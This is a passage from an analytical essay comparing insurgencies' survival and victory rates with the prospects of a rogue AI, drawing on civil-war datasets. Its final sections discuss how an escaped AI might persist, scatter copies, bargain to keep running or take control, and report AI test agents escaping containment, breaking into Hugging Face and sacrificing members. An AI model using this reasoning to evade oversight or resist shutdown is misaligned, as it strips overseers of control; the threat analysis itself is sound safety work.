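SIGAR's interim report of May 2022, as quoted by VOA, called the decision by two American presidents to withdraw the "single most important factor" in the Afghan army's collapse. The final report lists the withdrawal first among six short-term causes. *The Reasons for the Collapse of Afghan Forces*, published by the think tank CSIS, also blames the way the United States cut its support, but describes the Afghan state as a house of cards that took twenty years to build and failed on the civil side as much as the military one.

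The Afghan government badly weakened itself. In mid-2020 it replaced about 100 of 364 district police chiefs, mostly with young officers who had no ties to their districts. The army's centralised contracts delayed food and fuel for months. Khalid Payenda, the government's last finance minister, suggested that so many soldiers existed only on paper that there was hardly an army left to fight.

Comparing the same movements at different times also supports the collapse view. The Taliban entered Kunduz in 2015 and 2019 and lost it both times, but kept it in 2021, when American aircraft did not come in strength. HTS and its allies lost 40 per cent of their land to an army with Russian air support, and less than five years later defeated the same army when it lacked that support. By then they had better training and a joint command, and one of Urlati's interviewees credits their speed to the training.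 But it is hard to tell how good the training was, because so many of the opposing soldiers fled.

The case for the insurgents' strategy is stronger in Afghanistan. Schroden rejects the impression American officials gave that the army fell in eleven days without a fight. Some units fought until they ran out of ammunition, and the Red Cross treated more than 4,000 wounded Afghans in the first ten days of August. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Afghan Army Collapsed Under Taliban's Pressure* fairly distinguishes the commandos, who fought hard almost to the end, from most other troops, who made deals, surrendered or went home.

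The Taliban had also caused much of the collapse. They had cut the roads before the Americans left, and the soldiers who surrendered in May were mostly hungry, surrounded and in contact with someone who offered to let them live. SIGAR therefore includes the Taliban's campaign among its six causes of the collapse. Schroden had expected the army to defend the cities until 2022. He later said he had given too little weight to morale and to the Taliban's skill in undermining it.

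After the earlier Soviet withdrawal, in February 1989, President Najibullah's government survived for more than three years. Rebels with Pakistani support attacked the eastern city of Jalalabad the month after the troops left and failed badly. The government fell in April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union and its aid had disappeared. Thomas Barfield, an anthropologist who spoke to SIGAR, attributes its survival largely to Najibullah's leadership, which he thinks Ghani lacked. The steady supply of Soviet weapons and food was probably just as important. The rebels of 1989 were also split among rival parties and attacked a large garrison head-on before isolating it, whereas the Taliban had one command and left the cities until last.

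Syria offers another comparison, because two insurgent groups had survived there until Assad fell. The Islamic State was still living in hidden cells, while HTS governed territory and had an army there. When the government collapsed, HTS took the capital, and the Islamic State did not take a single town. The comparison is imperfect, because American aircraft hit more than 75 Islamic State targets on the day Assad fled, and few Syrians wanted the group back. But even without the bombing, a few men in each hiding place could hardly have occupied Damascus.

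The loss of foreign support seems to explain when each government fell. The insurgents' preparations explain why they were the ones who took over and, in Afghanistan, part of why the government fell so fast. The government's collapse probably mattered more in HTS's victory, because Assad's army gave way faster than either side seems to have planned for.

Neither movement won while it was scattered. The Taliban survived partly by hiding, but they began to mass against bases in 2020 and took the cities with large forces. HTS never dispersed. Both lasted until their opponent's allies left, and by then each had an army it could gather. Such an opportunity is hard to plan for. In 2020 experts expected Idlib, which HTS controlled, to surrender, and in 2021 American intelligence reportedly expected Kabul to hold for at least six months. Both forecasts underestimated the insurgents.

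## What the data on civil wars show

The Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham are well known because they won. Many other movements hid for years without taking power, and few people outside their own countries remember them, so famous cases can make survival seem to lead to power more often than it does. Counting all the civil wars since 1945 partly corrects for this, but the results depend a good deal on how researchers decide which conflicts are big enough to count as wars, how each side fought and what counts as winning.

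### Irregular and conventional wars

Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, classified 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 that each killed at least 1,000 people. They divided them into guerrilla (irregular) wars, conventional wars with front lines, and wars in which both sides were weak and lightly armed, such as the fighting between militias in Liberia.

| | Irregular wars | Conventional wars |
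|---|---|---|
| Average length, for wars that had ended | 113 months | 40 months |
| Rebels won | 11% | about 40% |
| Government won | 66% | 38% |
| Draw | 22% | about 22% |
| Average deaths in battle per month | 1,258 | 3,038 |

In irregular wars, governments won six times as often as rebels, while in conventional wars the two sides won about equally often. Irregular wars also lasted almost three times as long as conventional ones on average, or more than twice as long once Balcells and Kalyvas allowed for differences between the countries, such as income and terrain.

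A draw here means a settlement in which the government made some concessions but neither side got everything it wanted. Rebels won only if the government conceded all or nearly all of their demands, which is close to the definition of power used here. The government's 66 per cent includes wars that ended without concessions even if the army had not destroyed the rebel organisation. Some of the losing rebel groups therefore survived, so the table measures power much better than survival.

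Balcells and Kalyvas think guerrilla warfare makes a rebellion easier to start and sustain but no more likely to win. They think it is known as the best weapon of the weak partly because of a few famous wars, such as those in China, Cuba and Vietnam, and partly because irregular wars are long and exhausting, which leads people to assume that the rebels are doing well.

The article's footnotes imply that 78 of the 147 wars were irregular and 49 conventional, so the 11 per cent of irregular wars that rebels won amounts to eight or nine victories in sixty years. If Balcells and Kalyvas had classified three of the rebels' conventional victories as irregular, their odds in irregular wars would have been about one to four instead of one to six. Rebels would still have lost most of these wars, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

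Their statistical tests control for the country's wealth, population and terrain, foreign support for each side, the length of the war and several other factors. With these controls, the odds of a rebel victory were still about four times as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones. The margin of error is very wide, from about 1.3 to 13 times.

Balcells and Kalyvas repeated the test on a broader dataset of conflicts from 1946 to 2008, including smaller ones that killed more than 100 people a year. In that dataset, rebels' odds of winning were about two and a half times as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The result for governments is firmer. In both datasets, their odds of outright victory were about a third as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones. We can therefore be fairly confident that governments usually beat rebels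 who avoid open battle, and less confident that rebels who fight in the open usually do much better.

FORRT's *Does Warfare Matter?*, an entry in an online atlas of attempts to repeat published studies, describes how other researchers re-ran the article's code and reproduced 10 of 14 claims. They could not check the other four because some of the code was missing. This suggests that most of the arithmetic is sound, but they did not check how Balcells and Kalyvas had classified each war, where a mistake would matter more.

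Their classification is also only a rough guide to whether rebels chose strongholds or dispersal. They classified whole wars, so a war like Syria's, in which one insurgent group governed a province while another hid in cells, would get one label and one outcome. They did not record whether rebels held strongholds either. Guerrillas in an irregular war may defend a mountain base, and an army in a conventional war may give up one position after another. The one-to-six figure describes lightly armed rebels facing much stronger armies. Most of these rebels had to disperse at least some of the time.

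### Stronger groups fight differently

Rebels don't choose between the two kinds of war at random, which statisticians call a selection problem. Only a group with a lot of men and heavy weapons can hold a front line against an army, and such a group would probably have a better chance of winning whatever it did. The table therefore doesn't show that a guerrilla movement could raise its chance of winning from 11 to 40 per cent by forming regular units and holding a front line. The Tamil Tigers tried roughly this and were destroyed.

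Suppose strong rebel movements win 40 per cent of the time and weak ones 11 per cent, however they fight. If all the strong movements fight conventionally and all the weak ones fight as guerrillas, the win rates will match those in the table, even though the choice of method makes no difference. A weak movement that formed regular units because of the table would still have an 11 per cent chance of winning, and in practice probably less, because the army could surround those units.

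Balcells and Kalyvas give good reasons to think there is a selection effect. Rebel groups in conventional wars tend to be much larger than those in irregular wars. Many of the conventional wars after the Cold War were between parts of a former national army, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. These rebels had tanks and officers from the start and never needed to hide. Libya's rebels in 2011 could fight along a front line because NATO aircraft made up for the government's advantage. Balcells and Kalyvas interpret the outcomes as reflecting the relative strength of the two sides, and they do not claim that a weak group can improve its chances by switching to conventional war.

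A better test would follow groups that switched from one type of fighting to another, but Balcells and Kalyvas found only 12 wars in which this happened. That is too few to settle the matter, and the switches would not be random, because a movement usually concentrates its forces when it has grown stronger or its enemy has weakened. With so few switches, at least three-quarters of the conventional wars must have been conventional from the start, so most of the rebels in the right-hand column of the table were not guerrillas who had built an army as Mao recommended. Perhaps few movements manage this, or perhaps some did, but their long wars were given a single label.

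The data also leave out some failed rebellions, both hidden and open. The main dataset omits some cases in which a strong state faced a very weak insurgency, such as Argentina between 1974 and 1977, and many clandestine groups never kill enough people to be included. Adding these groups would make the record of rebels who hide look even worse. But neither dataset counts failed coups, and armies crush some open revolts before 1,000 people have died, so the record of rebels who come into the open is also missing some of its quickest defeats.

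### Time, sponsors and sanctuary

RAND studied 89 insurgencies, looking at how long they lasted and what the insurgents had, such as foreign money or a place to hide. The median insurgency lasted ten years, close to the nine and a half years that Balcells and Kalyvas give as the average for irregular wars. Insurgencies that were clearly losing by about the tenth year typically took until the sixteenth to die out. RAND found that the government's chances improved slightly with time, though the relationship was weak, and concluded that insurgents do not win simply by outlasting the government.

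Balcells and Kalyvas found a somewhat different pattern, which appears among the control variables in one of their tables. They estimate that an extra ten years of war cut the odds of an outright government victory by about two-thirds and multiplied the odds of a draw by about two and a half. The odds of a rebel victory hardly changed. FARC's settlement after 52 years fits this pattern well.

The two studies disagree about whether time helps the government, perhaps partly because a draw is hard to distinguish from a government victory with concessions. Governments that can win quickly also do so, which leaves the more evenly matched wars to drag on. Neither study found that time helps rebels win, which counts against the saying that the guerrilla wins if he does not lose, at least as a general rule. But survival does seem to improve a movement's chances of getting some kind of deal.

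Foreign sponsors made a larger difference in RAND's cases. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, leaving aside wars with mixed results or no result yet. When the sponsor withdrew its support completely, the insurgents lost about four times as often as they won. RAND calls this one of its most statistically robust findings. Steady support seems to matter more than having many sponsors. In Angola, more than a dozen countries helped the rebel group UNITA, but none was dedicated to it. Its rival, the MPLA, had consistent backing and overtook it.

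RAND warns that its findings are correlations. In the Greek civil war, one of its examples, losing a sponsor was only one cause of the insurgents' defeat. Yugoslavia stopped helping the Greek communists and closed its border to them in July 1949, and the Greek army beat them within weeks. But by then they had also given up guerrilla warfare to defend strongholds in the Grammos and Vitsi mountains, and the United States had rebuilt the army that attacked them. Sponsors may also abandon insurgents who are already losing, which would make the withdrawal look more damaging than it was.

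Balcells and Kalyvas found that foreign support for rebels roughly doubled the length of a war but had no clear effect on who won, though it helped rebels win in one alternative version of the test. This conflicts with RAND's findings less than it seems to, because Balcells and Kalyvas recorded whether each side had substantial support during the war, while RAND's most striking result concerns what happens when support stops. In some of the wars in their data, both sides also received foreign help, which may have cancelled out.

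Depending on a foreign backer can hurt governments as well. In RAND's cases, governments that received money and equipment from abroad lost more often than those that received troops or other direct military help, and did slightly worse than governments with no foreign help. Governments that ask for help may already be in trouble, which probably explains some of this. RAND also thinks foreign support almost always makes a government dependent, and gives South Vietnam and Cuba as cases where the support was inconsistent or ended at a bad time. The Afghan army's collapse in 2021 would fit the same description.

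RAND found that insurgents rarely survived or succeeded without a sanctuary. A sanctuary inside their own country may have been just as valuable as one abroad, and one abroad improved their chances of winning only if the host country offered it willingly. This makes sense because fighters hiding in an unwilling country have to avoid two police forces, as ETA's leaders did after France turned against them in 1984. An unwilling host is also unlikely to let them train, store weapons or treat their wounded openly.

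A sponsor often provides the sanctuary too, so the two are hard to separate. RAND notes that insurgents who lose one frequently lose the other. Pakistan gave the Taliban both, while FARC survived for decades without a great-power sponsor and, for most of its war, without a safe neighbouring country.

### Hierarchies, networks and the Marxists

When an insurgent group scatters into cells, its leaders usually find it harder to give orders and its members have to decide more for themselves. In the extreme case, the group becomes a loose network. RAND found that unified hierarchies did better than fragmented networks, though most insurgencies mixed the two. Networks are harder to destroy by killing their leaders, but a network probably could not have organised the quarter of a million porters at Dien Bien Phu.

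It's not clear how much of the difference is due to organisation. Urban insurgencies tend to be more networked than rural ones, and insurgents rarely win in urbanised, middle-income countries, where the police are usually stronger. So networks may lose more often partly because they operate in places where any insurgent group would do badly. A group that is already succeeding and has a sanctuary to meet in may also find it easier to maintain a hierarchy.

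The Marxist movements of the Cold War are a useful test because many were designed as disciplined hierarchies. A typical unit had a military commander and a political commissar, who answered to the party, and the party ran schools, women's groups and other organisations among the civilians it governed. In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) compared these "revolutionary socialist" rebels with others. The Marxists' wars lasted longer and killed more people in battle, but the Marxists were no more likely to win, which Balcells and Kalyvas had not expected.

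They suggest that this happened because Marxists threatened to overturn the whole social order, which frightened governments and their supporters into fighting them much harder. RAND's idea that military strength can backfire is similar. Their explanation is an interpretation of the result, and they could not observe it directly in most wars. They also describe the governments that Marxists fought as relatively strong, so facing harder opponents may have cancelled out any advantage the rebels gained from their organisation.

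Good organisation seems to have given Marxist rebels endurance and fighting ability without a better win rate. They also tended to have more generous foreign backers, although Balcells and Kalyvas found that foreign aid alone could not explain how well they fought. Thaler (2026) says in *When Rebels Win*, an interview about his book on rebel governments, that backing from the Soviet Union, China and their allies helped many rebels survive longer and eventually take power. That can be true even if Marxist rebels won no more often than others, because they fought a large share of the wars of that era and so could still win many of them.

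### Reaching the capital

A movement that wants to overthrow a government normally has to take the capital, which usually means gathering its fighters in one place. In *Capitals Under Siege*, Uzonyi (2025) examines why some rebel groups that reach the capital win and others don't. He classifies the groups by whether they formed inside the capital and whether they dig in there or attack from a distance.

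| Approach | What the rebels do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Siege | Form elsewhere, then dig in around the capital | The Taliban at Kabul, 1996 |
| Blitz | Form elsewhere and rush the capital from far away | Alliance National at N'Djamena, Chad, 2008 |
| Camp | Form in the capital, leave, and attack it from outside | Al-Shabaab at Mogadishu after 2011 |
| Divide | Form in the capital and fight from inside it | Jamaat al-Muslimeen in Port of Spain, Trinidad, 1990 |

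The blitz in Chad nearly succeeded. Three rebel groups joined forces in the deserts of Darfur, in neighbouring Sudan, and on 1 February 2008 their fighters set out to cross nearly 800 kilometres of Chad. They entered N'Djamena the next day, surprised the army and reached the presidential palace by 3 February. Then the army brought up tanks in front of them and helicopters behind them, and by that evening the rebels were retreating. They had put most of their strength into the first attack and had no position near the city to fall back on.

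Rebels who besiege a capital can wear the army down for longer, cut off water and electricity, and hold a defensive position if the government counter-attacks. They also keep their supporters behind them, while the army may surround rebels who fight inside the capital, along with the people who shelter them. This happened to the Jamaat al-Muslimeen, who captured Trinidad's prime minister and surrendered after five days.

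Uzonyi's data cover 1989 to 2019, with one entry per year for each rebel group fighting a government. Rebels won in 7 of the 44 entries in which they besieged the capital (16 per cent) and in 16 of the other 1,803 (just under 1 per cent). Blitzes were the most common approach but did not clearly improve their odds of winning. The advantage of sieges held in every version of his main test, including one that compared each group with itself in other years.

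But 37 of the 44 siege entries passed without a rebel victory, and 16 of the 23 rebel victories came without a siege that year. Attacking the capital can also be a sign of desperation. One of Uzonyi's examples of a failed attempt is the Tamil Tigers' 2009 attack on Colombo, a raid by two light aircraft while the Sri Lankan army was closing in on the Tigers' last territory.

The selection problem applies here too, because a group has to beat the army in much of the country before it can surround the capital. Uzonyi controls for each group's strength relative to the government, on a five-point scale, and finds that some weak groups have tried sieges and some strong ones have tried blitzes. He also estimates how likely each group was to attempt a siege and uses this to correct the estimated effect of sieges on winning. The correction made little difference.

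This is reassuring but not conclusive. The method needs something that makes a siege more likely without directly affecting who wins, and Uzonyi uses whether the rebels wanted to overthrow the government. That aim could affect the outcome in other ways, and with only 23 victories the test could easily miss a bias. Comparing a group with itself in different years doesn't remove the problem either, since a group will probably besiege the capital in the year when it is strongest and closest to winning. A siege is probably a good way to finish a war that is already going well, and it may itself make victory more likely.

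Uzonyi's findings fit the histories of the Viet Minh, the Taliban in the 1990s and other movements that eventually gathered large forces and kept them in place fairly well. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's twelve-day advance on Damascus in 2024 looks more like a blitz against an army that barely resisted. The comparison leaves out movements that stay scattered, because a few hidden cells can attack a capital but cannot besiege it.

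Even rebels who capture the capital may not end up in power. Uzonyi points out that the old government may go into exile, the rebels may split, or other armed groups may go on fighting. After the Taliban took Kabul in 1996, their opponents still held much of the north, and five years later those opponents returned to the city with American air support.

### What counts as a rebel victory

Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, argue that researchers have grouped very different outcomes under the label "rebel victory". They distinguish these outcomes by how threatening the defeated government remains, how much foreign powers contributed to the victory, and how divided the winners are. They expect these differences to affect whether the country stays unstable afterwards.

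Two rebel victories in the Central African Republic illustrate this. François Bozizé, a former army chief, took the capital, Bangui, in 2003 with help from Chad. Séléka, a loose coalition of rebel groups that took up arms in late 2012, drove him out in March 2013. Its leader became president but could not control his fighters, and resigned the following January amid widespread killing. By 2021 Bozizé was leading a rebel alliance again. Many datasets would record two rebel wins, but by the definition used here, Séléka had power for less than a year.

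How often rebels win also depends on whom one asks:

| Who made the estimate | Share of civil wars that rebels won |
|---|---|
| Joakim Kreutz's dataset, as Uzonyi reports it | 13% in the Cold War, 4% since |
| Phayal, Mason and Gurses, as Young and Florea report them | About 10% since 1945 |
| The Correlates of War dataset, as Young and Florea report it | 21% since 1945 |
| Thaler | Nearly a quarter since 1945 |
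| Philip Martin, as Young and Florea report him | Up to a third |

Thaler's figure and Uzonyi's differ by far more than their dates can explain. If rebels won 13 per cent of wars before about 1990 and 4 per cent afterwards, their share over the whole period must be between 4 and 13 per cent, well below a quarter.

Thaler defines victory broadly to include rebels who broke away and founded a new country as well as those who took over the central government. Rebels broke away in Eritrea and Bangladesh, for example, where the old government kept its capital but lost part of its territory.

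The number of conflicts in the denominator probably matters even more. Kreutz's dataset comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year and can count the same conflict more than once if it dies down and starts again. Many of these small conflicts fade, and almost none ends with rebels taking power. Uzonyi counts 23 rebel victories between 1989 and 2019. If these are about 4 per cent of all endings, there were nearly 600 endings in three decades. Balcells and Kalyvas, who required 1,000 deaths, count only 147 wars over six decades.

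Their numbers also allow a rough check on Thaler's figure. Rebels won 11 per cent of 78 irregular wars and 40 per cent of 49 conventional ones, or about 29 wars. Half of the 20 wars between weak, lightly armed sides ended in draws, so rebels won at most ten of those. In total, rebels won between 29 and 39 of the 147 wars, or 20 to 27 per cent. This is close to Thaler's figure and to the rate in the Correlates of War dataset, which also has a high threshold. The two rates are therefore compatible, since rebels have won about a fifth to a quarter of large civil wars but a much smaller share of all armed conflicts.

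It is less clear whether rebels win less often than they did in the Cold War. In their main dataset, Balcells and Kalyvas found that rebel victory was more likely after 1990, after allowing for other differences, and in the broader one they found no change. Both datasets stop before 2010. The fall from 13 to 4 per cent may partly reflect a growing number of small conflicts that end without a winner, and not only worse prospects for rebels who fight large wars.

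The higher figure is probably the better guide for a movement that already has thousands of fighters and controls some territory. The lower figure is more accurate for one that is just starting out, with a few dozen members in hiding, but it is still too high because most such groups never fight a conflict large enough to be counted.

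## What the record implies for the aims of a rogue AI

Most armed groups that stay in hiding never govern anything, but a rogue AI might not be trying to govern. If it only aimed to keep running, it could succeed in conditions where an AI that aimed to rule would fail.

To persist, an AI only has to keep running somewhere outside the control of its developers and governments. To bargain, it has to get people to concede something, such as permission to keep running, in exchange for useful work or an end to some harm. To take control, it has to make decisions people would otherwise make, and enforce them when people object. ETA persisted for decades, FARC and the IRA bargained, and the Taliban took control.

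The phrase "loss of control" can blur these aims. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel on AI used the phrase for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Such an AI has persisted, but it may not control anyone. Similarly, Iván Mordisco does not run Colombia, though its army has failed for years to stop him.

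The closest real event so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues. That is a fair criticism of how people describe the July agents, which seem to have been after a good score. The argument below is about a system with lasting aims of its own, which nobody has shown to exist.

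### The argument from insurgency

The history of insurgencies suggests that a scattered AI would be unlikely to take control:

1. If a weaker force occupies a known site, a stronger enemy can attack it there.
2. The weaker force can avoid this by scattering.
3. Movements that stay scattered seldom take power.
4. An AI that aims at control therefore has to concentrate resources at some point, or find a sponsor, and its pursuers then have a chance to find and attack it.

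This argument implies that an AI could be at large for years and be no closer to control than ETA was. It depends on software being like a band of fighters in the ways that matter, which is only partly true.

### A data centre as a stronghold

Governments could attack a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that sabotage is so easy that it will shape relations between the great powers. They say that if one state seemed about to dominate the others with AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with anything from a covert cyberattack to an armed strike on the data centre. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

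A rogue AI confined to one building would be easier to attack than a state, because it would probably have no army or nuclear weapons to protect it. It would also be worse supplied than the French at Dien Bien Phu, who received supplies by parachute, because electricity can't be delivered that way. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and autonomous robots. The rogue AI's opponents could cut the building's power without storming it.

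A sponsor could change this. The Americans never sent an army after the Taliban's leaders in Pakistan, partly because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. A data centre in a nuclear-armed country would have similar protection if the government there wanted to keep it running. Gruetzemacher points out that a country could manage a major incident involving AI spread across borders only by cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

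Attacks on infrastructure also hurt the people who depend on it. Gruetzemacher divides the possible responses into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre, and the next shuts down networks, groups of data centres and robots. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which he thinks would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He suggests that governments use each class only when the AI is doing roughly as much damage as the response would. Under that rule, an AI that did little harm would be safe from the harshest measures. Until the early 1980s, FARC was protected in a similar way, because it was too small a threat for the government to make a serious effort against it.

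The attacker also has to know that a stronghold exists, so one that nobody has noticed is, for the moment, as safe as a hiding place. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's growing capabilities.

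### Scattered copies

Scattering would probably protect software even better than it protects people. In 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed or captured most of the Islamic State's senior leaders, and the group lost their experience and contacts. If every copy of an AI has the same abilities, losing any one of them matters much less. But the copies would also share the same weaknesses, so a method that finds or disables one may work on the rest.

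Researchers disagree about how dangerous scattered copies of a rogue AI would be. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of AI agents that copy themselves without permission, and found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. The analysis is now mostly of historical interest, because the models it concerned had yet to show most of the necessary skills. Sceptics have replied that such agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly resisting attempts to shut them down, and would fall behind developers with far more computing power. Some of the people who worry more about these agents agree that governments could keep them small. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone could eliminate the last few copies, which matters a great deal if the AI aims to survive and much less if it aims to take control.

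Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. Insurgencies fall into similar categories, though the parallels in the last column are loose.

| Gruetzemacher's type | Capability | Entrenchment | A rough parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue | Low | Low | ETA in its first years |
| Swarm of self-copying agents | Low to moderate | High | The Islamic State's cells, 2009–2012 |
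| A capable system that has just escaped | High | Low | The Red Army leaving Jiangxi in 1934 |
| Rogue AI in the full sense | High | High | The Taliban in 2021 |

He describes a capable system as vulnerable for a short time after it escapes, because it still depends on computers its pursuers can identify. The Red Army was similarly exposed on the Long March, when it had left one base and not yet reached another. It lost most of its people but recovered within a few years, so defenders who inflict heavy losses during such a period have not necessarily won.

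### Fighters who do not desert

Insurgent movements put much of their effort into finding and keeping recruits. FARC lost thousands of fighters to desertion, and the Afghan army dissolved partly because its soldiers accepted the Taliban's offers to let them go home. A rogue AI could add members by copying itself, and the copies would not have families to return to or depend on wages.

Shared aims among copies could matter even more for how an AI fights than for how many copies it has. Biddle thinks movements need strong institutions before their scattered groups can trust one another to hold ground. Copies with the same aims might have that trust without such institutions. If so, an AI could combine the safety of dispersal with the coordination of a regular army, which very few insurgents have managed.

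The July incident offers weak evidence on this. According to *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, a commentary that cites the BBC and other news reports, 1,206 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some persuaded others to end their own runs to collect information for the group, which suggests that the group was more willing to sacrifice individual members than most guerrilla forces are.

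But about 500 agents did not join, and the messages alone don't explain why. Some may have finished their tasks or never learned of the plan. The agents also weren't all copies of the same model. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an internal research prototype drove most of the activity and that agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in some of it. They also shared a task that OpenAI had given them. Copies separated for a long time, with different experiences and instructions, might develop different aims, and a rogue AI might then face a split like Karuna's.

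### Computing hardware

A scattered AI would most lack computing hardware, because the most capable models need many specialised chips, and most of those chips are in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, the scarce material that governments learned to track in the nuclear age. They expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. A rogue AI's power should depend on the same two things, and if it stayed scattered it would have far fewer chips than its pursuers.

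A rogue AI would also depend on its enemies for supplies. Mao's guerrillas could live on grain from the villages they governed, and FARC funded itself with coca grown in its own districts. An AI needs power stations and chip factories that people run, so it could not wreck the economy without cutting off its own supplies. It could escape this dependence only by controlling its own factories and robots, which would be hard to conceal.

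Training a better model or running the largest ones takes a great many chips in one place. Coordinating an attack takes far fewer, because scattered programs can strike at the same moment, as the July agents more or less did. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved like those agents might be able to take over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

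This is a forecast, and six months have not yet passed. If it came true, the argument from insurgency would need changing, because an AI could do enormous harm without gathering its resources in one place. That would not mean the AI was in control. A botnet can damage and threaten on a far larger scale than ETA could with bombs, but clandestine groups have seldom turned that kind of pressure into power. A botnet of that size would also give every government a reason to act against it at once, whereas the Islamic State's cells mostly troubled Iraq and Syria.

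Human insurgents have also never been much cleverer than the armies they fought, and a rogue AI might be. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If a fugitive AI were that far ahead, we could learn little about its chances from figures for civil wars since 1945. But even with better weapons, Hernán Cortés needed sponsors and a concentrated army. He had only several hundred Spaniards when he first marched on the Aztec capital, and he took it in 1521 after a siege in which tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies did much of the fighting.

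### Whom time favours

Waiting does not by itself help rebels win, and the movements that won after a long wait mostly had an opportunity that others created, such as the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. A persistent AI could also wait for such an opportunity. It would not grow old and die as Marulanda did, or tire of hiding as guerrillas in the jungle can.

However, a copy that escaped in 2026 and never improved would be out of date by 2030, when its pursuers would have that year's AI models. To keep its position, it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers did, with much less hardware. Perhaps it could steal their advances, but that would mean breaking into places that people watch closely.

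Amodei's essay called for a more cautious pace of AI development, and there are good reasons for that before any AI has escaped. If a capable AI were already at large, though, a pause by developers might also give it time to catch up. A common reply is that a world able to enforce a pause on AI companies could keep hardware from a rogue AI too. That is plausible, but a fugitive AI would be harder to police because, unlike a company, it has no offices or staff for inspectors to visit.

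Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon may take large risks. Such a system would be under pressure to act before it was ready. Giap in 1951 and the Taliban in 2006 came into the open too early and lost, but both had a sanctuary to go back to. An AI without one might lose everything, though it could still do a lot of damage first.

The speed of the final move matters as much as the length of the wait. Coming into the open is dangerous only if someone notices and can act in time. The Taliban were in the open for three and a half months in 2021, while Hayat Tahrir al-Sham reached Damascus in twelve days. If an AI could gather resources and use them within a week, its pursuers might learn about it too late, as OpenAI's delay in July suggests.

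### Why bargaining would be hard

Data on civil wars suggest that movements that survive for a long time are more likely to get some kind of deal. An AI would have more trouble getting one, mainly because it could not easily prove that it was keeping its side. When FARC disarmed, thousands of identifiable people left the war, and ETA gave the French authorities a list of its arms caches. Some fighters kept their guns, but both governments could see roughly what they had received. If an AI surrendered a thousand copies of itself, nobody could be sure that no others remained.

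The AI would have little reason to trust the government either. FARC's leaders remembered the murders of Patriotic Union members, and it took a special tribunal and seats in Congress to reassure them. No court protects an AI, and a government that had promised to let one keep running could switch it off as soon as officials felt safe. The AI might therefore prefer to keep some means of causing harm, which would make the deal less attractive to the government.

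A deal is possible. A rogue AI with useful skills could offer to work for the government, which few guerrillas can do for a state they have been fighting, and it might accept very little in return. But a government that thought the AI was a weak fugitive would probably prefer to hunt it, as Spain preferred to arrest ETA's members once France was helping.

### Power without territory

Insurgents need territory largely because they have to be near people to govern them. An AI might instead gain influence through people who already hold power, which civil war datasets would not count as a rebel victory. Sinn Féin shows some of what political influence can achieve, since it took the IRA's cause into government although the IRA held no territory. But a history of armed struggle can also put voters off, as it did with FARC's party, and people who knew that an AI had gone rogue would probably be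 wary of its allies.

Gruetzemacher considers influencing people an uncertain route for an AI. He draws on a proposal by two RAND researchers to protect critical systems with physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. For example, robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations would keep a manual shutdown that nobody could disable through a network. An AI would then have to depend on methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people to help. The Taliban's phone calls to surrounded garrisons worked so well because the soldiers were hungry and expected no relief, so how secure people feel may matter as much as how persuasive the AI is.

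An AI might also never need to escape. A system already deployed in a developer's data centres or a government's armed forces would start with the concentrated resources that a fugitive lacks, as rebels do when they begin with part of a national army. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November 2026 that the July agents came back from Hugging Face and took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computers. IBTimes UK, summarising OpenAI's investigation, reported only that the agents gained access to systems outside their test environment. In both accounts, the agents were using hardware that someone else owned and powered.

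Humans could also lose control gradually, without a rebellion. Gruetzemacher calls this slow capture and classes it as accidental. Over many years, people come to depend on AI systems, forget how to do the work themselves and stop supervising the systems properly. The history of insurgency offers little help with this case, which doesn't resemble a war, or with the previous one, which resembles a coup. Both seem more likely to end in lost human control than an escape followed by a long recovery in hiding. The argument from insurgency may therefore be broadly right about fugitive AIs but offer little reassurance about AI in general.

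### What players did in the exercises

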